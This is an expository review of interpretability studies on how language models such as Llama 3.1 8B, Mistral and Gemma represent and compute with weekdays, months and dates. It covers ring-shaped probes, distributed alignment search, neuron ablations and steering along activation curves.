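where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation over all the task's prompts, $P^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of the probe and $c(\alpha')$ is the point on the unit circle for a new day $\alpha'$. The probe reads the new activation as exactly $\alpha'$, and the rest of the activation takes its average value. If $\alpha'$ is Thursday, the model should complete "Two days from Monday is" with "Saturday". The researchers tried every other day and month in every prompt, which gave 294 tests for weekdays and 1,584 for months.

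They compared this with replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day, replacing only its first five principal components, and replacing the whole activation with the average. In early layers, setting the point on the ring worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with the new day's. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt. The ring they had found with a sparse autoencoder also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average logit difference between the old and new answers was −2.01 with that ring and −2.58 with the one from principal components.

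Two coordinates are therefore enough to determine which day the later layers use, so the ring affects the answer. Setting the ring also usually worked better than replacing the five principal components. That comparison is less informative because replacing the components left any trace of the old day in the rest of the activation, while the ring intervention erased it.

Engels and colleagues then moved the activation to points off the ring, with radii from 0 to 2 and 100 different angles, and recorded which day scored highest. In layer 5 of Mistral, the highest-scoring day depended mainly on the angle. They concluded that the model represents the day by its angle. But later layers could produce the same result with a much simpler mechanism, scoring each day by a dot product with the point's position in the plane. Doubling the radius would then double every score, and the same day would still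 score highest. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the model rotates anything.

A rotating algorithm is plausible, because small networks trained only on modular addition do use one. In the "clock" algorithm, a network represents each number as an angle and combines the angles with identities such as

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b.$$

August is at 240°, and adding six months (180°) gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or February. Engels and colleagues suggested that Mistral and Llama may use this algorithm or a related one called "pizza". Their evidence was a ring of answers at the last token. The ring appeared clearly at layer 25 of Mistral after they subtracted what the starting day and the step could each explain separately, though it was not visible in the top principal components. A ring would also appear if the model had found the answer in another way and then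 represented it as a day of the week.

### How distributed alignment search works

In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues looked for the algorithm itself in Llama 3.1 8B. They mainly used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a subspace by its effect on the model's output.

The researcher first writes down a hypothesis about the calculation. For "two months after April", the hypothesis might be that the model represents a starting month and a step, then combines them into an answer. If so, changing only one of these should change the answer predictably. For example, replacing the model's representation of the starting month with the one from "six months after October" should change the answer from June to December.

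DAS then searches for a subspace that makes this prediction come true. Let $h_o$ be the activation for the original prompt and $h_c$ the activation for the other prompt, at the same layer and token. If the columns of $R$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length one, the patched activation is

$$h = h_o + R\left(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o\right).$$

This replaces the coordinates inside the subspace and leaves the others unchanged. Training adjusts $R$ to raise the probability of the predicted answer, here "December", while the language model's weights stay fixed. The final score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of test pairs for which the model gives the predicted answer.

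Feucht and colleagues trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested on 512, using only prompts that the model had answered correctly. That left roughly 188 prompts about months, so most prompts in the test pairs must have appeared in training, paired with different prompts. A high score at a single layer could partly reflect how flexible the search is. A sharp change between neighbouring layers, with the same method and amount of data, is more informative.

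### Adding in base 10

The scores changed sharply at layer 18. Just before that layer's feed-forward network, the researchers could use subspaces of at most 16 dimensions at the last token to change the starting month, weekday or hour in 93% to 99% of tests, and the step in 96% to 99%. Just after it, changing the starting month succeeded about 80 percentage points less often, but the researchers could now change the answer in 85% of tests for months, 98% for weekdays and 94% for hours. The feed-forward network at layer 18 therefore seems to combine the starting month, weekday or hour with the step.

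Ordinary addition followed a similar pattern at the same layer, which suggested that the model might answer calendar questions by adding. To test this, Feucht and colleagues patched activations between the two tasks. They combined the subspaces DAS had found for the answers in each task and replaced only the coordinates inside the combined subspace.

Patching from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February", the month that 14 corresponds to. Patches from addition problems gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for each kind of calendar question. For months, they did so about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly.

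Patching in the other direction gives stronger evidence. When the researchers patched activations from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. Across month questions, the model output the expected sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The patch never made a month more likely. The outputs also differed between questions whose sums were 9 and 21, although the answer to both is September. These sums would be the same point on a ring of twelve months, so the model must still hold the full sum at this stage.

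The model could also compute the right sum but give the wrong month. For questions it had answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", patching into addition revealed the correct sum (here 30) in 63% of cases. These errors probably arise when the model converts the sum into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not investigate how that conversion works.

They also used circular probes on five principal components to look for a ring of answers at the last token, and could not reliably find one until layers 22 to 25. This alone is weak evidence against a ring at layer 18. Engels and colleagues could see the ring of answers only after subtracting other information, so an earlier ring could lie outside the first five components.

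Errors on questions that pass December are also weak evidence. A model that rotates around a ring should answer "four months after November" as accurately as "four months after January". Llama 3.1 8B answered every question correctly when the month's number plus the step was at most 12, but only 55% when the sum was higher. The higher sums include steps of up to 24 months, which makes those questions harder in other ways. The published accuracy implies that, with steps of at most 12, the model correctly answered about two thirds of the questions that pass December. Llama 3 8B, with the different prompts that Engels and colleagues used, correctly answered 77 of the 78 such questions. The difficulty therefore depends on the prompt or the model version, and it can't show which algorithm the model uses.

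### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to individual feed-forward neurons. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two numbers that it computes from the activation, then adds a fixed direction to the activation in proportion to the product. The researchers selected the layer-18 neurons whose output directions lay substantially inside the DAS subspace for sums. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, passed their threshold.

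The table shows the model's accuracy, for steps of up to one full cycle, when they set the output of different neurons to zero.

| Task | All neurons active | 28 neurons off | All others in layer 18 off | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |

The last two conditions together make a strong case that the model relies on these 28 neurons for much of its accuracy and can do without nearly all the others in that layer. But its accuracy stays well above chance without the 28, so other parts of the model must also contribute to the answer.

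The neurons fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, the same periods that probes find in sums. In the hours task, one period-5 neuron multiplies two numbers, one that is large when the starting hour is divisible by five and another that is large for steps of 1, 6, 11 and so on. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one factor similarly depends mainly on the starting hour and the other on the step. Multiplying them lets the neuron respond to particular combinations of hour and step.

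The neurons in a group share a plane, and their output directions add up to an arrow that points to the sum. For 18:00 plus four hours, the sum is 22, so the arrow should point to 0° in the period-2 plane, 144° in the period-5 plane, 72° in the period-10 plane and 36° in the period-20 plane. The short periods help separate neighbouring numbers. Switching off only the two period-2 neurons shifted probability to adjacent answers, such as the months just before and after the right one.

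The algorithm appears to follow a circular geometry, but the circles are those of base-10 numbers, and none of them has a period of 7, 12 or 24.

### Turning the number circles

To test the number circles directly, Feucht and colleagues trained sine and cosine probes on addition and used them to steer the calendar tasks. "Four months after March" has the sum 7. To change it to 6, they computed the angle $\theta_T = 2\pi \cdot 6/T$ for each period $T$. They kept the radius $r_T$ that the probe measured in the original activation, multiplied it by a factor $\alpha$, and changed the activation until the probe's outputs were

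$$\hat{c} = \alpha r_T\cos\theta_T, \qquad \hat{s} = \alpha r_T\sin\theta_T.$$

Going from 7 to 6 means rotating by 180° in the period-2 plane, 72° in the period-5 plane and 36° in the period-10 plane. The model should then output "June" instead of "July".

Averaged over prompts, steering moved probability to the intended answers in all four tasks, although the probes were trained only on addition. This supports the view that the angles carry the sum. But steering worked only with a large radius, which here measures only the strength of the intervention. The radius used, $\alpha = 10$, puts the activation far outside its normal range. Even then, results varied between prompts. Steering largely failed for "three months after January" but mostly worked for "seven months after January". The later layers probably use other information as well. The probe directions may also be inefficient for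 steering, because a probe's weights differ from the pattern by which activations change.

The evidence is least consistent for weekdays. Patching worked best with Monday numbered 5, but steering worked best with Saturday numbered 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they don't understand how the model numbers the days. The 28 neurons clearly matter for weekday questions, but the step-by-step account is more complete for months and hours.

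### How far the calendar results conflict

The two sides mostly experimented on different places in the model. Engels and colleagues changed the starting day at its own token, in early and middle layers. Feucht and colleagues studied the last token, where the model combines the day with the step. They also found the ring of starting days at the day's own token. Both sets of results can therefore be right. The ring can identify August before the model treats it as 8, adds 6 and converts 14 into February.

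Engels and colleagues described the rings as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks and suggested a clock-like calculation with days or months. The patching results in Llama 3.1 8B are hard to reconcile with that algorithm, because the model distinguishes 9 from 21, which are equal modulo 12. If the ring supplies only the starting month, the model doesn't benefit from December lying next to January. This fits the earlier finding that copying better month circles into Llama raised its calendar accuracy by only one percentage point.

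Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions that count forward. A model could use a different method for a question such as "How many months are there between July and September?", and Mistral 7B could work differently from the model they studied. Applying the same patches to Mistral would test the second possibility directly. If patches from its month questions also produced sums above 12 in addition prompts, the clock explanation would become much less plausible for Mistral too.

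### A date probe that the model seems to ignore

In *When and How Long?*, Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) report a case in which a probe recovers dates accurately, but removing its subspace has almost no effect on the model's accuracy. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" A circular probe at layer 1 recovered the day of the year with an $R^2$ of 0.981. Removing the probe's subspace lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, or about two of the 332 questions.

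They also trained a four-dimensional subspace at the same layer with a version of DAS. Removing it lowered accuracy from 42% to 0%, while removing random four-dimensional subspaces lowered it by 0.04 points on average. The pattern was similar in three other models with up to 9 billion parameters, where removing the DAS subspace lowered accuracy by 44 to 51 points.

The angle between the two subspaces was about 88°. Fadnavis and colleagues call it the readout–mediator angle, because the probe reads information out and the DAS subspace is supposed to carry the computation. They conclude that the probe's direction is unrelated to how the model calculates durations.

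### What an angle of 88 degrees means

An angle close to 90° is unremarkable in a space with thousands of dimensions, because random directions are usually about that far apart. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions sum to 1 and have equal expected values, so its expected squared cosine with any fixed direction is 1/2,304. A typical cosine is therefore 1/48, which corresponds to 88.8°.

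For subspaces, researchers use principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on. For two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i\right] = \frac{k^2}{d},$$

so a typical angle is about $\arccos\sqrt{k/d}$. With $d = 2{,}304$, this gives 88.3° for planes and 87.6° for four-dimensional subspaces. The measured angles were 88.3° and 87.9°. The probe's directions were thus no closer to the DAS subspace than random directions would be.

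This rules out a substantial overlap between the two subspaces but does not establish that the probe's subspace is irrelevant. The top four principal components were also almost perpendicular to the DAS subspace (86.7°, about one degree below the chance level), but removing them caused a drop of 18.5 points. Fadnavis and colleagues acknowledge that a subspace can be perpendicular to the DAS subspace and still affect the output by another route.

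Their mathematical link between angle and damage also needs strong assumptions. If the output depends only on the DAS subspace, changes at a limited rate $L$, and the activations have the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, then removing another subspace changes the output by an average squared amount of at most

$$L^2\sigma^2\sum_i \cos^2\theta_i.$$

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. In Gemma, the variance between dates was concentrated in about 12 of the 2,304 dimensions. A small overlap between subspaces can therefore have a much larger effect than the formula allows if it falls along a direction with high variance. The first assumption is the conclusion the experiment is supposed to test.

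### Damage is easier to cause than a specific answer

The two studies searched for their DAS subspaces in different ways. Feucht and colleagues looked for a subspace where a patch would make the model give one particular new answer. Fadnavis and colleagues looked for the subspace whose removal did the most damage. Their paper describes this training as minimising the model's error, but the final errors it reports are negative, which is impossible for the stated measure. The supplement describes the search as maximising the effect of removal, which fits the results.

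A model can fail at a date question for reasons unrelated to dates. With the subspace removed, none of Gemma's answers began with a whole number, so the subspace could encode the fact that the prompt asks for a number, or part of the wording that leads the model to give one. Consistent with this, the sparse-autoencoder features closest to the subspace at layer 1 responded to forms of "to be", which occur in the questions.

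Other tests show that the damage is fairly specific. Removing the subspace did not affect accuracy on 80 addition prompts or 80 counting prompts, though it lowered accuracy by 10 points on a third set, about removing items from a sequence. The model therefore does not need the subspace for every numerical answer. But when the researchers changed the style of the date questions, removing the same subspace lowered accuracy only from 17.5% to 8.5%, so part of what it contains may be specific to the original wording.

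The DAS subspace held about 19% of an activation's length, compared with 4% for a random subspace and 3% for the probe's. Removing the DAS subspace therefore changed the activations much more, so the random subspaces are again a weak control. The reported ratio of 1,050 between the two effects is also unstable, because it divides 42 points by the effect of removing a random subspace, which is indistinguishable from zero.

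Redundancy could also explain why removing the directions the probe reads does no harm. Even if an intervention erases the sine and cosine of the date, the activations may still contain faster waves that repeat two or three times a year. Together, those waves distinguish all twelve months, so later layers could still identify March and June. The probe would then have read information that the model uses, but from only one of the places that hold it.

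Fadnavis and colleagues tried INLP and LEACE, two stronger ways to remove readable information, and neither lowered accuracy. LEACE is designed to leave no linear readout of its target. If it worked as intended here, extra linear copies of the sine and cosine at that layer and token cannot explain the result. Other information about the month still could, as could copies of the sine and cosine at other tokens. The implementation notes appear to place the edit just before the answer, where later layers can still receive the dates from earlier in the prompt.

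The researchers could test more directly whether the model uses the probe's plane by writing a new date into it and replacing the rest of the activation with its average, as Engels and colleagues did for weekdays. If changing March 15 to April 15 lowered the model's answer by about 31 days, that would show the model can use the plane. The researchers could also use DAS to search for a subspace that produces the same change. The angle between that subspace and the probe's plane would be much easier to interpret than the angle between the plane and a subspace that makes the model stop answering.

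### High scores in an untrained network

The same paper has clearer evidence that probe scores can mislead. The researchers applied their date probe to Pythia 1.4B at different stages of training. Its $R^2$ was already 0.956 before training, when the weights were random, and had risen only to 0.998 by the end.

These numbers are less surprising given what a probe could achieve from the month alone. A month covers about 30° of the year, or ±15° around its middle. If the probe maps every date to the average point of its month, its predictions have a radius of $\sin(15^\circ)/0.262 = 0.989$, where 0.262 is 15° in radians. The resulting $R^2$ is about $0.989^2 = 0.977$. The untrained network scores below this, and Gemma's 0.981 at layer 1 is barely above it.

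Even a network with random weights gives "March" and "April" different vectors, and the researchers kept dates from every month in the probe's training data during cross-validation. The probe could therefore have learned from its labels where to place each month.

A measure that did not use the probe changed much more. The researchers compared the activations for different dates and calculated how much of the variation in their similarity followed a single yearly wave. This share rose from 0.002 to 0.063 during training. The untrained network therefore had almost no calendar ring of this kind, even though the probe's predictions formed one.

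The paper's results on other tasks also call for caution. A probe for single-digit addition had an $R^2$ of 1.0, and removing its directions had no effect. But the test used only 25 prompts in a 2,304-dimensional space, so a perfect fit means little.

### Steering along the curve

Removing a subspace tests whether the model depends on it. Researchers can also steer the activations to test what happens between the points they normally observe. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, compares two paths through the weekday activations of Llama 3.1 8B. One follows a curve fitted through the seven days, and the other runs straight from the first day to the last.

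Steering along the curve from Monday to Friday changed the most likely answer from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and then Friday. When steered along the straight line, the model gave probability to words that are not days. Goodfire concludes that steering should follow the geometry of the concept. The post also mentions similar results for months, letters and ages, and for a model that predicts the position of a car on a hill.

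The straight line fails because it passes through a region where ordinary weekday activations don't occur, so the later layers receive an unfamiliar input. If the days are evenly spaced on a ring of radius 1, the midpoint between Monday and Friday is only 0.22 from the centre. The curve passes through the averages for Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, so it is unsurprising that the model outputs those days along the way.

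A chain of short straight lines from each day to the next would be a stronger baseline. It would pass through the same averages without assuming a smooth curve, and its points would never be closer than 0.90 to the centre. If the smooth curve still gave cleaner answers between the days, that would support a continuous representation. The post reports neither this comparison nor any numerical results. In the equal-step steering by Gupta and colleagues, the answers changed little near each day and then switched quickly, which suggests that the smooth curve's advantage might be small.

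Engels and colleagues found no comparable breakdown when they moved Mistral's activations inside the ring. But they recorded only which day scored highest, so they would have missed any probability that went to other words. They also kept the rest of the activation at its average, whereas moving in a straight line through the full activation space changes the day's other dimensions as well.

### When activations and outputs form the same curve

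Goodfire also compared the shape of the activations with the shape of the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities for the possible next tokens. To measure how far apart two lists $p$ and $q$ are, the researchers used the Hellinger distance,

$$H(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2},$$

which is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no outcome in common. With this distance, the outputs for the seven days also formed a rough circle. When the model answered "Monday", for example, it gave more probability to Sunday and Tuesday than to Thursday.

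They then reversed the steering experiment. They fitted a curve through the outputs and searched for changes to the activations that would make the outputs follow that curve, without using the curve they had fitted to the activations. The path they found had a shape similar to the activation curve.

This supports a closer connection between the activations and the model's output than a probe can establish. The activation curve seems to lie where changing the activation moves probability smoothly from one day to the next. An accurate probe would not guarantee that, because the model could ignore the direction the probe reads. For instance, the effect of steering towards an emotion did not always match the angle of the steering vector.

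The two curves should agree somewhat even if the model does not calculate with the ring, because the outputs depend on the activations and both curves pass through the same seven days in the same order. Their similarity is informative mainly between the days, where neither set of averages determines the path. Researchers could measure it by comparing the distance between the two activation paths with the distance to another path that passes through the same averages but bends differently. They would also need to check that the search for output-based changes does not favour smooth or short paths by design.

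The match also doesn't show which algorithm the model uses. In the same Llama model, Feucht and colleagues found that the answer appears on a calendar ring only after the model has computed a sum in base 10. So moving the activation around that ring could change the day the model names without affecting how it added the numbers. To connect the ring to the addition, researchers would have to change the starting day at the input, measure the resulting change in the sum at layer 18, and show that the sum changes continuously as the activation moves between two days.
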